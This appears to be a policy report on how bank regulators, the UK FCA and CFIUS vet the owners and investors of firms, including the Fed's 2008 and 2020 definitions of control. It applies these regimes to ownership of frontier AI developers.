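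Judging buyers' integrity has caused the most argument. In 1984 the Fed's staff told Congress that they found it hard to refuse someone on the basis of raw intelligence or hearsay that no court had tested. A House report replied that the agencies were treating buyers like criminal defendants, although nobody loses their liberty by being refused a bank. It argued that the agencies needed only a rational basis for refusing a buyer, not a conviction.

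The same report described Orrin Shaid, a convicted felon who secretly acquired Ranchlander National Bank in Texas by using his girlfriend as the buyer. The OCC did not discover his involvement, and the bank failed a little over a year later. Congress responded in 1986 by adding the duties to investigate, verify and publish.

The D.C. Circuit later held in *Peder B. Sletteland, Petitioner, v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, Respondent* (1991) that an agency may refuse a purchase that shows the potential for future problems. But the Fed has based its refusals mainly on things it could document, such as debts, warrants and gaps in the paperwork.

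### Why withdrawals matter

Greenlee and Knestout counted the notices that the three agencies decided between 1979 and 2017.

| Agency | Allowed | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | 5,812 | 12 | 0.2% |
| FDIC | 2,450 | 33 | 1.3% |
| OCC | 982 | 73 | 6.9% |

Most refusals came early. From 2008 to 2017, the agencies together decided about 1,650 notices and refused one. That notice came from a would-be buyer of Urban Financial Group who had no banking experience and had not disclosed or explained past arrests.

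These figures may understate how often the review stops a purchase, because a buyer who expects a refusal can withdraw first. Over the whole period, buyers withdrew 94 notices from the OCC, more than the OCC refused. Fed staff may tell an applicant that they cannot recommend approval, which lets the applicant withdraw quietly.

From 2023 to 2025, the Fed handled 2,501 bank applications of every kind, including mergers and new branches, according to its *Bank Applications and M&A*. It denied two, and applicants withdrew 151. Some withdrawals are in effect refusals, but others happen because applicants change their plans. Fed staff judged that 9 of the 15 withdrawals in the second half of 2024 raised issues under the statutory tests. In the first half of 2016, applicants withdrew 42 applications, 22 of them after staff had warned that approval was unlikely, the ABA Banking Journal reported.

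So the review stops many more applications than it formally denies, perhaps dozens for each denial. It must also deter some people from applying, though nobody can count them. But a withdrawal produces no reasoned decision for a court to review or for the next buyer to learn from. If an official pressured an unpopular buyer for political reasons, the public record might show only that the buyer chose to withdraw.

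### BCCI and First American

The worst known failure of bank owner vetting involved the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), a fast-growing bank based in London and chartered in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands. In 1981 a group of Middle Eastern investors sought to buy Financial General Bankshares, a Washington banking group later renamed First American. They were buying through a company in the Netherlands Antilles, so the Fed reviewed the purchase under the 1956 Act.

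The Fed had good reason to ask about BCCI, because in 1978 the SEC had accused it of belonging to an undisclosed group that was buying up Financial General's shares. At a hearing in April 1981, the investors and their lawyer Clark Clifford, a former defense secretary, assured officials that BCCI would have no part in owning or running the company. The Fed approved the purchase that August.

BCCI had lent money to the supposed owners, with their First American shares as security. When they defaulted, they forfeited the shares and BCCI gained control. The Fed's later investigation found secret and sham loans. In March 1991 BCCI admitted that it had acquired a controlling interest in First American, by then the largest financial institution in the Washington area, without asking for approval. Regulators in several countries shut BCCI down that July. Clifford said that BCCI had deceived him too.

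The Fed's review failed to establish who the real buyer was and whose money was paying. The Fed did ask, but it accepted a false answer that it could not easily check because the proof was in a foreign bank's books. A stricter standard of integrity would not have helped, because the Fed would have applied it to the nominees instead of the real buyer.

A second safeguard failed because it did not cover foreign lenders like BCCI. This rule, in force since 1964, required American banks to report any loan secured by a quarter or more of another bank's shares. Congress extended the rule to foreign lenders in 1991 and dropped it for domestic lenders only in 1996.

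The First Western refusal of 1999 shows a better approach. The Fed had evidence that the buyers might be fronts for a third party, but it could refuse them for failing to document the source of their money, without having to prove who the third party was.

### The British test from 10%

Britain vets the owners of financial firms under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, leads on banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) leads on most other firms. The FCA's *Prudential Assessment of Acquisitions and Increases in Control* (2024) explains how the FCA applies the Act.

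In Britain, anyone who decides to acquire 10% of a firm's shares or votes must notify the regulator first, although some types of firm have a higher threshold. Reaching 10% makes the investor a controller, who must notify the regulator again before reaching 20%, 30% or 50%. In the United States, 10% only creates a presumption of control, which the investor can rebut.

A smaller holder is also a controller if it has significant influence over management. The FCA considers whether the board almost always follows the holder's recommendations and whether the firm depends on intellectual property or outsourced services from the holder. An important supplier with a small stake could therefore need approval.

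The test of reputation has two parts, integrity and professional competence. The FCA assesses integrity every time, even for someone it has approved before. It presumes that the buyer has a good reputation unless it has reliable evidence or reasonable grounds for doubt, but a clean criminal record is not enough on its own. It can consider pending investigations, credible press reports, a series of minor incidents, and the integrity of close relatives and business partners. The standard of competence rises with the influence the buyer will have, so a passive investor needs less financial expertise than a majority owner.

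The British approach would answer the complaint in the 1984 House report, because it lets officials openly weigh evidence that falls short of a conviction. It would also give them more room to act on rumour. To try to limit this, the FCA's guidance has officials consider whether several independent sources agree and whether their account has stayed consistent over time.

### The dispute over index funds

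An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, so its manager can end up with 10% of a bank's shares without choosing that bank. An FDIC resolution cites an estimate by the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst that the three largest managers, Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, together held a median stake of 21.9% in S&P 500 companies at the end of 2021.

Asset managers avoid review as controllers by committing to remain passive investors. The FDIC signed such an agreement with Vanguard in 2019 (FDIC, 2019). From that year, according to Banking Dive, managers could certify their own compliance.

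In 2024 two FDIC directors, the Republican Jonathan McKernan and the Democrat Rohit Chopra, pushed for tighter rules. In *Monitoring Covered Fund Complexes’ Compliance with Passivity Commitments*, McKernan proposed requiring index fund managers with more than 5% of a large number of FDIC-supervised banks to file notices for their larger stakes or accept monitoring. At the time, an investor buying into a bank's holding company did not have to notify the FDIC if the Fed was reviewing the purchase. In August the FDIC proposed ending this exemption because it feared that large managers could have an outsized influence on banks, according to Steptoe's *FDIC Board of Directors Rolls Back Several Biden-Era Rulemaking Actions*.

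Vanguard signed a stricter agreement on 27 December 2024. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Vanguard promised that at banks where its funds hold 10% or more, it would not seek board seats, replace senior managers, press for higher dividends or try to change strategy. It also agreed to be audited and to report regularly to the government. It kept its right to vote, and the agreement did not cover the big banks that the Fed regulates.

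The FDIC sent BlackRock similar terms within an hour, with a deadline of 10 January. BlackRock replied that the deadline was unrealistic. It was also reportedly hoping to wait for the Trump administration before making any agreement (del Castillo, 2025, *BlackRock and Vanguard own huge amounts of bank shares*). The FDIC moved the deadline to 10 February. On 12 February, Johnson and Brush (2025) reported in *BlackRock hopes to end dispute with FDIC over bank stakes* that the two sides were still trying to settle.

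On 3 March, after the Trump administration had taken office, the FDIC (2025) withdrew the proposed rule, arguing that it would have made investors file the same notice with two agencies. That was a fair objection to the paperwork, but it did not address who checks the investors' promises. At the end of 2025, the Fed still had several long-pending asset manager cases.

The dispute was partly about what passivity means. A manager with a tenth of the votes can influence a chief executive without ever contacting them, because a chief executive who wants to keep the job has to consider how the manager will vote. An agreement can forbid lobbying and board nominations, but it can't remove that influence unless the manager also gives up its votes.

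### A bank-style review for AI developers

A law modelled on the 1978 Act would cover domestic buyers of frontier AI developers, whom foreign ownership caps miss. If it presumed control at 10%, it would apply to an American billionaire who became a developer's largest shareholder, well before they had a majority. Requiring buyers to document the source of their money would also make it harder for a foreign state to hide behind a nominee, though the regulator would need either access to foreign lenders' records or the willingness to refuse approval without them.

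The fitness test would be harder to apply to AI developers. Bank regulators have seen many banks fail, and they know that dangerous buyers tend to be short of money, deep in debt or new to banking. They also examine the bank after the sale. A regulator of AI developers would have no comparable history to learn from, and the most dangerous buyer might be rich, experienced and free of any criminal record. The *Sletteland* ruling suggests that a court might let such a regulator act on the potential for future problems, but the regulator would still need evidence of what the buyer intended to do.

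Congress would also have to decide how to treat people already in control. If it copied the 1979 exemption, today's founders could keep or increase their control without filing a notice.

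## CFIUS review of foreign investors, from 1975 to 2026

CFIUS can review purchases in any industry, but only those by foreign buyers, and it considers only whether a purchase threatens national security. Bank regulators vet large buyers of any nationality.

President Gerald Ford created CFIUS by executive order in 1975, when oil-exporting countries were looking to invest their new wealth and some members of Congress worried about what they would buy. The committee could study foreign investments but not stop them. In 1987 the Japanese company Fujitsu tried to buy Fairchild Semiconductor, an American chip maker, and dropped the plan after US officials objected. Congress responded in 1988 with the Exon-Florio amendment, which added section 721 to the Defense Production Act and let the president block foreign takeovers. The president soon delegated deal reviews to the committee, according to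 the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026).

In 2006 CFIUS cleared DP World, a company owned by the government of Dubai, to buy the British firm P&O, which ran terminals at several American ports. Members of Congress from both parties objected, and DP World agreed to sell the American terminals. The Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007 then wrote CFIUS into statute. The act made a longer investigation the default when a foreign government controls the buyer or the deal involves critical infrastructure, and required senior officials to certify the results.

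The 2007 Act still covered only deals that could give a foreigner control. A Chinese investor could therefore take a small stake in an American technology start-up, send someone to its board meetings and learn a lot about the company without gaining control. In 2018 the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) extended review to some investments that fall short of control and to some purchases of land near sensitive sites. It also introduced the first mandatory filings. Its main regulations took effect in February 2020.

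### Which investments CFIUS can review

CFIUS has jurisdiction over any deal that could give a foreign person control of an American business. It interprets "control" broadly, to mean something like "substantial influence", according to Cleary Gottlieb's *CFIUS Shifts Focus of Critical Technology Mandatory Notifications to Export Controls*.

CFIUS can review some purchases of a company's assets, as well as purchases of its shares. In one official example, reproduced by the regulations website CustomsMobile, CFIUS can review a foreign company's purchase of an American business's assets for use abroad. In another, a foreign company buys only a piece of software, without staff or customer lists, and this part of the rules does not cover the purchase. A sale of a model's weights alone might therefore fall outside CFIUS review, although export controls could still apply.

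FIRRMA's extension covers "TID U.S. businesses", which work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The regulations define critical technologies mainly by export control lists, which include weapons, nuclear equipment and many products with both civilian and military uses. A frontier AI developer would probably qualify as a TID business because of the personal data it holds on its users. Whether its models count as critical technology depends on what the export control lists contain at the time.

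A foreign investment in a TID business that doesn't bring control is a "covered investment" if it gives the investor any one of these rights, which FindLaw lists in its copy of the rule:

- access to important technical information that isn't public
- a seat on the board, an observer's place at its meetings, or the right to nominate a director
- a part in substantive decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting shares

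There is no minimum stake, so an investor with 1% of the shares and an observer seat is covered. Some investors from a few close allies, including Britain and Canada, are exempt from this category but not from review when they acquire control. The eCFR also sets out an exemption for foreigners who invest through a fund, even if they sit on its advisory committee, provided they can't control the fund or its manager and don't gain any of the listed rights.

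### When investors have to file

Most filings are voluntary, but two kinds are mandatory. One is required when an investor acquires a "substantial interest" in a TID business and a single foreign government has a substantial interest in the investor, under the eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations*. The eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* sets the threshold at 25% of the votes for the investor's stake in the American business and 49% for the government's stake in the investor.

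The other exception applies to critical technology. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) requires the parties to file if the American company would need a licence or other authorisation to export its technology to the investor, or to certain owners behind the investor. Cleary Gottlieb notes that this test applies even if the company has never exported anything.

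Investors often file when they don't have to, because a cleared deal normally gets a "safe harbor". CFIUS then cannot reopen it, except in cases such as when the parties gave false information or broke a mitigation agreement. If the parties don't file, CFIUS can review the deal even years after it closes.

### From filing to decision

The parties can submit a short declaration or a full notice. After a declaration, CFIUS can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, begin a review itself, or tell the parties that it can't reach a conclusion on the information it has.

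| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Assessment of a declaration | 30 days |
| Review of a full notice | 45 days |
| Investigation, if the review leaves concerns | Up to 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances |
| President's decision | 15 days |

A full notice can therefore take up to 120 days. It can take much longer if the parties withdraw the notice with CFIUS's permission and file again, which resets the deadlines. A lapse in government funding also pauses them.

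CFIUS analyses the threat from the investor, the weaknesses of the American business and the likely consequences if the investor exploited them. This analysis partly overlaps with a fit-and-proper test, since CFIUS considers whether investors have shown an intent to harm national security, whom they have ties to, and whether they have done business in sanctioned countries. Its staff can also use classified intelligence, so they are more likely than a casino investigator to discover a hidden plan.

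If CFIUS finds a risk, it can negotiate or impose a mitigation agreement. The CFIUS annual report for 2025 lists measures such as keeping the foreign investor away from certain technical information, separating computer networks, restricting who may hold certain jobs, and appointing a government-approved security officer. A proxy agreement goes further by giving the investor's votes to someone acceptable to the government. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) reports that CFIUS can give the parties as little as three business days to respond to proposed terms.

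If no agreement would be enough, CFIUS can refer the deal to the president, who can block it or order the investor to sell. To do either, the president must find credible evidence of a threat to national security and conclude that other laws don't deal with it adequately. Courts can't review those findings, but they can review the procedure. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that had bought wind farm projects in Oregon, was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

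### The figures for 2025

CFIUS published its figures for 2025 in August 2026. The table combines them with counts of abandoned deals from Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | 109 | 116 | 140 |
| Full notices | 233 | 209 | 207 |
| Notices that went to investigation | 128 | 116 | 114 |
| Notices withdrawn | 57 | 49 | 61 |
| Withdrawn notices whose deals the parties abandoned | 14 | 7 | 10 |
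| Presidential decisions | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Only 51 of the 140 declarations in 2025 were mandatory. CFIUS cleared 92 declarations and asked for a full notice in 36 cases. It cleared 67% of all the deals within the 30 days for a declaration or the first 45 days for a notice, not counting days lost to funding lapses.

The parties to 51 of the 61 withdrawn notices filed again, mostly to gain time to negotiate, so a withdrawal means something different here than in banking. The parties abandoned the other ten deals, three of them for commercial reasons. The remaining seven were in effect refusals, because CFIUS either saw no way to reduce the risk or proposed terms that the parties rejected. Counting those seven and the two presidential orders, CFIUS stopped only a small share of the deals it reviewed, though it may have deterred others.

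CFIUS counts presidential orders by the year the parties filed, so its two for 2025 do not include the January 2025 order on U.S. Steel, a case filed in 2024. But Kirkland & Ellis list U.S. Steel as one of the two. The second order was probably President Trump's January 2026 order against HieFo, a Chinese-controlled company that bought chip-making assets from EMCORE in New Jersey two years earlier.

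Mitigation is more common than prohibition. CFIUS adopted measures or conditions for 25 of the notices filed in 2025, about 12%, and cleared 15 of those deals. At the end of the year it was monitoring 234 sets of agreements and conditions. Its member agencies made 40 site visits that year, down from 79 in 2024, so they can't have visited most of the companies. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis thinks the funding lapses explain the fall better than any change of policy.

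CFIUS also looks for deals that the parties did not report to it. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases, examined 90 of them, opened formal inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. Its sources include public tips, press reports, commercial databases and classified reporting.

### The golden share in U.S. Steel

President Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review and let the purchase go ahead that June, on condition that Nippon Steel sign a national security agreement and that the US government receive a "golden share", which carries special rights out of proportion to any money invested.

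According to Dechert, the golden share is perpetual and gives the government consent rights over specified matters, including moving the company's headquarters out of Pittsburgh and shifting production abroad. Production capacity is clearly connected to national defence, but the location of the headquarters is at most weakly connected to it. Like Skydance when it made its promises to the FCC, the buyer needed permission and accepted terms that the government might have struggled to impose on an existing owner.

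For an AI developer, a golden share could let the government veto a transfer of model weights or a sale to a hostile buyer, and the veto would outlast the original deal. But it would also give every later president some legal control over the company, including one who wanted to use its models for private ends. Kirkland & Ellis warns against treating the U.S. Steel case as a template, because it involved a lawsuit by the companies and a change of president midway.

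### Jupiter Systems

Jupiter Systems makes equipment that displays many video and data feeds on one wall of screens. Its customers include the US military and operators of critical infrastructure. Suirui, a Chinese company, bought Jupiter from the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn in 2020 without telling CFIUS.

CFIUS asked for a filing in 2024. It found that a company on the US government's list of Chinese military companies held an indirect interest in Suirui and could appoint one of Suirui's directors. On 8 July 2025 President Trump ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter within 120 days. CFIUS extended the deadline twice, to 3 February 2026, according to a court filing by the Justice Department (2026).

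Suirui missed the final deadline, and on 9 February the Justice Department sued. It was the first lawsuit to enforce a presidential order under section 721 in the law's 37 years. Suirui said it was willing to sell on reasonable terms, but argued that CFIUS had not disclosed enough of its evidence and that the government had not shown any harm to national security in the years since the purchase.

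On 26 May the federal district court in Washington ordered the appointment of a receiver to run Jupiter until the sale. The judge found that only taking control away from Suirui would deal with the risk during the lawsuit. As of August, Kirkland & Ellis described the case as still being litigated.

The Suirui case shows that CFIUS can undo a purchase long after it closes, a risk that the buyer of a bank does not face once its notice is approved. But Suirui had controlled Jupiter for more than five years before the president's order, and it kept control for most of another year. If a hostile owner copied an AI developer's model weights in its first week, a forced sale years later would not remove the owner's copy.

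### The fast track for known investors

In February 2025 the Trump administration issued its America First Investment Policy, which called for quicker reviews of investors from allied countries and tighter limits on those from China and other adversaries. That May the Treasury began piloting the Known Investor Program, in which some of the investors who file most often agreed to complete a detailed questionnaire about themselves so that CFIUS could vet them before they proposed a deal.

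The Treasury asked for public comments on the CFIUS Known Investor Program in February 2026. In September, Fitzgerald reported that an American official expected the full programme to start in 2027 (*US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*, 2026). The programme will be voluntary, and it will neither guarantee approval nor excuse anyone from a required filing (HSF Kramer, *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program*, 2026). Dechert adds that nothing so far changes CFIUS's jurisdiction or the legal time limits.

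The programme moves CFIUS a little closer to vetting owners as bank and casino regulators do, since it examines an investor separately from any one purchase. But the policy behind it focuses mainly on whether an investor is independent of America's adversaries, and an investor independent of China can still have harmful plans of its own. Investors from the United Arab Emirates, whose state funds have invested in American AI developers, filed 61 notices from 2023 to 2025, more than investors from any other country except China and Japan. If they qualified for the fast track, officials would have a file on them in advance but might also face pressure to examine each new deal less closely.

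### An 8% stake in an AI developer

Suppose a foreign government's investment fund wants to buy 8% of the voting shares of an American AI developer that is a TID business. The fund has no other connection with the developer. It would also get an observer seat, so its representative could attend board meetings and speak, but not vote.

The fund would probably not control the developer. In one of CFIUS's examples, an investor with 13% and one of seven board seats has no control, and this fund would have a smaller stake and no vote on the board. That would change if the fund also received a veto over the budget or the right to end a crucial computing contract.

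But the observer seat makes the purchase a covered investment, so CFIUS can review it even if the representative never attends a meeting or learns anything technical.

The rule on foreign governments doesn't make a filing mandatory, because 8% of the votes is well below the 25% threshold. The fund would still have to file if the developer made critical technology that needed a licence for export to the fund's country. Otherwise, the fund could either file to get the safe harbor or close the deal without filing and risk a later review.

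If the fund filed, CFIUS might require the observer to be an American citizen and to leave the room when the board discussed model security, or it might insist that the fund give up the seat. If CFIUS thought the fund itself was dangerous, it could seek to block the whole investment, as when it reportedly made a Saudi-backed fund sell its shares in the AI chip start-up Rain AI.

Suppose the fund buys the same 8% without the observer seat, gets no technical information, and has no part in decisions apart from voting its shares. The purchase gives it neither control nor any of the three rights, so CFIUS has no jurisdiction. The fund doesn't need to file, and CFIUS can't block the purchase even if it has good reason to distrust the fund.

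The amount of money makes no difference. If the developer were worth $500 billion, the stake would cost $40 billion, and the fund might be its largest outside shareholder. CFIUS could step in if the fund later acquired an observer seat or another listed right. It could also investigate whether the fund had an unwritten promise of influence, but only if it suspected one.

The rules therefore give investors a strong reason to give up formal rights. Without those rights, investors have a harder time stealing technology or directing the company, but they can still have influence as an important source of money. That influence was also the main objection to the Gulf funds' stakes in Paramount.

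### Why CFIUS never reviews an American citizen

CFIUS can review a transaction only if it involves a "foreign person". That means a foreign national, government or company, or any business that one of them controls, including an American one. A foreigner therefore can't avoid review by setting up a company in Delaware. US permanent residents also count as foreign persons.

CFIUS does not count an American citizen as a foreign investor, even one who also has another country's passport. A citizen could buy every share of a frontier AI developer without CFIUS review, whatever their criminal record or plans for its models. If a foreign state put up some of the money, CFIUS could examine that state's rights and whether it controlled the company making the purchase, but CFIUS would have no power over a buyer who was independent of that state.

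CFIUS can impose conditions on any party to a deal it reviews, including the American company. An American founder who sold shares to a foreign fund might therefore have to accept a security officer or limits on access to the company's models. But the conditions can address only risks that arise from the foreign investment, so CFIUS could not use the sale to address a danger the founder already posed.

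CFIUS generally examines investments in existing American businesses, so a foreigner who starts a new AI developer in the United States may also escape review. The America First Investment Policy directs officials to consider wider powers over such ventures, according to Dechert, but those powers would still apply only to foreigners.

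## The 2008 bank capital shortage and the Federal Reserve's 2020 definition of control

CFIUS has no power over a foreign fund that buys 8% of an AI developer's voting shares without any special rights. Under American bank law, the Federal Reserve looks beyond votes and formal rights when it decides whether a company controls a bank. It also considers the company's non-voting shares, its supply contracts with the bank and any executives they share. During the 2008 financial crisis, critics blamed this broad view of control for keeping investors out of banks that badly needed capital.

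### Three tests of control

Under the Bank Holding Company Act, a company controls a bank if it meets any one of three tests:

- it owns or can vote 25% or more of any class of the bank's voting shares
- it controls the election of a majority of the bank's directors
- the Fed finds, after offering a hearing, that it has a "controlling influence" over the bank's management or policies

The original 1956 Act contained only the 25% test and the test about directors. A company could direct a bank without meeting either test, so Congress added the test of controlling influence in 1970. The Act also presumes that a company with less than 5% of the votes has no control. Between 5% and 25%, whether a company has control depends largely on the Fed's judgment.

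The Fed has read "controlling influence" broadly. An investor can have it without being able to get its way on any particular issue. The Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020) quotes a 1997 appeals court ruling that control requires only "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank".

These tests apply to companies. An individual who buys bank shares in their own name goes through the separate review that Congress created in 1978.

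### What control costs an investor

A company that controls a bank becomes a bank holding company, which must accept examinations by the Fed, file regular financial reports and meet capital and liquidity requirements. The Act restricts its other businesses because Congress wanted to keep banking separate from commerce. The company must also act as a "source of strength" for the bank, which can mean putting in more money when the bank is in trouble. According to Mondaq's *Private Equity Investment in Banking Institutions*, these requirements also apply to the holding company's parent companies.

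Few private equity funds could accept this. These funds pool money from large investors, buy companies, often with a lot of debt, and try to sell them at a profit within a few years. A fund might own a restaurant chain and a software firm, which a bank holding company generally may not. It also expects to lose no more than it invested. Pillsbury describes most private equity investors as wary of taking a controlling stake in a bank.

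The Fed defends the system by arguing that influence and responsibility belong together. An investor that can steer a bank towards bigger risks shares in the profits if those risks succeed, so it should also have to help the bank if they fail. An investor that wants to limit its losses must therefore accept limits on its influence over the bank.

### The shortage of 2008

By 2008 many American banks had lost heavily on mortgages and needed new capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Private equity funds had money to invest, but the Fed's practice made large stakes unattractive.

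The Fed generally did not let an investor with between 10% and 25% of a bank's votes have a seat on the bank's board. It made exceptions mainly for investors with less than 15% when someone else held a larger block. Investors in the 10% to 25% range also gave passivity commitments, which typically barred them from seeking other shareholders' proxies and even from threatening to sell their shares. As a result, Simpson Thacher notes, most investors who wanted to avoid being deemed to control a bank kept their stakes below 10%, where they could still have a board seat.

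The American Banker opinion article *Update the Rules for Private-Equity Stakes* summed up investors' choices as a stake below 10% with ordinary shareholder rights, a passive stake of 10% to 25%, or full registration as a controlling party. None of these is very appealing in a crisis. An investor who puts several hundred million dollars into a bank with unknown losses wants to watch how the managers spend it. Under these rules, investors who went above 10% had fewer rights than those who stayed below it, unless they registered as controlling parties.

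### The policy statement of September 2008

On 22 September 2008, a week after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve relaxed its approach to investors who wanted to buy stakes in banks without being deemed to control them. Its *Policy Statement on Equity Investments in Banks and Bank Holding Companies* made three main changes.

| | Earlier practice | From September 2008 |
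|---|---|---|
| Total equity, including non-voting shares | Generally under 25% | Under one third, if the investor has less than 15% of the votes |
| Board seats for an investor with 10% to 25% of the votes | Usually none | One, or two if a bank holding company already controls the bank |
| Talks with management | Many investors promised not to try to influence the bank | Investors may argue for changes, but without threats |

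The change on total equity was fairly modest. In a bank with $1 billion of equity, an investor with few votes could safely hold up to about $333 million, compared with about $250 million before. The investor could not get around the limit on votes by buying non-voting shares that it could later convert, because the Fed counted those as voting shares from the start.

An investor's representative on the board could not chair it or any of its committees. An investor that took a second seat could not hold a share of the board larger than its stake in the bank, or more than a quarter of the seats. The Fed reasoned that the controlling bank holding company, which it already supervised, would be a counterweight.

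The new freedom to talk to the bank was probably more valuable to investors than it seems, because an investor could now press the bank to cut its dividend, leave a line of business, sell itself or replace its chief executive. The bank still had to make the decision itself, and the investor could not back up its advice by threatening to sell its shares or start a proxy contest, in which a shareholder asks the others for their votes.

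The Fed still objected to contracts that gave an investor a veto over hiring executives, raising capital or merging, and it still wanted limits on business dealings between the investor and the bank. A fund that wanted to run a bank still had to become a bank holding company.

### Whether investment followed

Private equity firms put a good deal of money into failed banks. Johnston-Ross, Ma and Puri calculate in *Private Equity and Financial Stability* (2021) that these firms acquired a quarter of the failed-bank assets that the FDIC sold. They also find that the firms tended to buy weaker and riskier banks, particularly where the local banks that might otherwise have bought them were also in trouble.

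FDIC staff also judged private equity investment useful. Between 2008 and 2013, 489 banks failed, and the FDIC arranged for other banks to take over some or all of the business of 463 of them. In *Private-Equity-Backed Acquisitions of Failed Banks, 2008–2013*, French, Hamm and colleagues (2021) conclude that private equity lowered the FDIC's costs and in several cases spared it from paying off depositors and liquidating the bank. They were assessing their own agency's work, and they acknowledge that some of the structures investors proposed raised concerns about the safety of the resulting banks.

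None of this shows that the policy statement caused the investment. The statement covered minority stakes, whereas many buyers of failed banks set up or took over a bank to buy them. Regulators also introduced other policies during the crisis that let private equity groups bid for failing banks. Bank assets had also become cheap, which would have attracted buyers under almost any rules.

It is even harder to say how much capital the control rules kept out. Mondaq's *Fresh Capital Is So Close*, an appeal for looser rules, argued that the previous year's deals were a small part of the private capital that could have been available. But investors with money to spend might not have bought bank shares at a price the banks would accept. The clustering of stakes just below 10% is better evidence because it shows that the rules changed what investors did, though it doesn't show how much capital the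 banks lost as a result.

### The 2020 rule

The 2008 statement still left most cases to the Fed's judgment. Investors had to study old decisions, hire lawyers who knew them, or ask the Fed's staff. In January 2020 the Fed unanimously adopted a rule that, according to the law firm Covington, put clear standards into regulation for the first time.

The rule sets out presumptions of control, which become stricter as an investor's share of the votes rises. The table shows the most an investor can have at each level without triggering a presumption.

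| | Under 5% of votes | 5% to under 10% | 10% to under 15% | 15% to under 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | Less than half the board | Less than a quarter | Less than a quarter | Less than a quarter, and not the chair |
| Senior officers shared with the bank | No limit | One, but not the chief executive | One, but not the chief executive | None |
| Business with the investor, as a share of the bank's revenues or expenses | No limit | Under 10% | Under 5%, on market terms | Under 2%, on market terms |
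| Contractual rights | No agreement to manage the bank | No rights that significantly restrict major decisions | Same | Same |
| Proxy contests to elect directors | No limit | No limit | For less than a quarter of the board | For less than a quarter of the board |
| Total equity | Under one third | Under one third | Under one third | Under one third |

An investor with 10% or more of the votes also can't fill more than a quarter of any board committee that can bind the bank on its own. The ban on agreements to manage the bank applies at every level of voting ownership.

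"Rights that significantly restrict major decisions" include vetoes over new lines of business, large investments, mergers, dividends or executives' pay. They also include a requirement to keep the bank's debt below a certain ratio, which is a common term in loan agreements. A bank can promise to consult the investor periodically, tell it about important events or give it the same financial reports as other shareholders without giving it such rights.

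Several provisions are meant to prevent evasion. The Fed treats options as already exercised, even if the investor can't exercise them for years. It can treat debt as equity if the debt works like equity. Once a company holds 5% of the votes, the Fed generally counts shares held by its directors, senior managers, controlling shareholders and their close relatives toward the company's stake. A company that sells down from a controlling stake generally remains a controller for another two years if it keeps 15% or more of the votes.

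The limit on total equity applies even if most of the investor's shares carry no votes. The Federal Reserve explains that a bank listens to its large shareholders because it may want more money from them later, and because a big sale by an unhappy shareholder would alarm the market. Critics of the Gulf funds' stakes in Paramount made a similar argument to the FCC. None of those three funds would have reached the Fed's threshold of a third of the equity alone, but their combined 38.5% would have triggered the presumption of control if the Fed had treated them as one investor.

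### A supply contract that creates control

Suppose a software company owns 12% of a bank's voting shares, holds one of the nine seats on its board and has no vetoes. It also supplies the bank's payment software on market terms for $20 million a year. That is 4% of the bank's annual expenses of $500 million, just below the 5% limit for an investor of this size.

The bank then asks the company to take over its fraud checks for another $6 million a year. The company replaces a supplier that charged the same price, so the bank's total expenses don't change. But the company now receives $26 million, or 5.2% of the total, so the rule presumes that it controls the bank, even though it has bought no more shares.

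With 9% of the votes, the company could have sold the bank almost $50 million of services a year, but with 16%, even the original contract would have been twice the limit.

The company could also trigger the presumption without doing anything. If the bank had kept the original contract but cut its total expenses to $400 million, the same $20 million would have been exactly 5% of them, which is enough.

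The company does not become a bank holding company automatically. The Fed can issue a preliminary finding of control, and the company then has 30 days to respond. It can offer a plan to end the relationship, for example by giving up the new contract or selling enough shares to fall below 10%. It can instead apply for approval as a controller, or contest the finding and ask for a hearing, where it might argue that the bank could easily switch to another supplier.

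The Fed originally proposed to count the contract's importance to the investor as well. It dropped that part after commenters pointed out that a supplier who depends on a bank has a reason to influence it but not necessarily the power. The Fed rejected requests from some commenters to raise the limits to between 25% and 50% of the bank's revenues or expenses, and from others to presume control only if the supplier threatened to end the contract. It also kept the right to look at smaller contracts that are hard to replace and that the bank needs for its core work.

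### Clear lines and near misses

Published limits make it faster and cheaper for banks to raise money, because an investor can work out in advance whether its stake would count as control. They also leave officials less room for favouritism, as a fixed cap on foreign ownership does.

But the table also shows investors how much influence they can acquire without Fed approval. One commenter warned the Fed that companies might gain more influence over banks without coming under bank regulation. Popeo (2020), a consultant, saw the same prospect as good news for shareholder activists, writing in *Fed updates rule on activists taking stakes in banks* that ambitious investors could now run more aggressive campaigns without the burden of Fed approval. Arnold & Porter (2020), a law firm, found the rule generally less restrictive than the standard passivity commitments, which the Fed stopped routinely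 requesting.

Each limit applies separately, so an investor can approach all of them at once. It could hold 14.9% of a bank's votes and 33% of its equity, fill two of the nine board seats, have one of its employees serve as the bank's finance chief, and sell the bank services worth 4.9% of the bank's expenses. It could also threaten to sell all its shares unless the bank changed its strategy. The Fed used to treat such threats as a possible sign of control, but the 2020 rule contains no presumption about them. Nothing in the table would make this investor a controller, although most people would think it had a lot of influence.

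The Fed can still find control on the facts of such a case, and it should if one arises. But it has said that it generally does not expect to find control unless an investor triggers a presumption, so an investor this close to every limit might reasonably expect no such finding.

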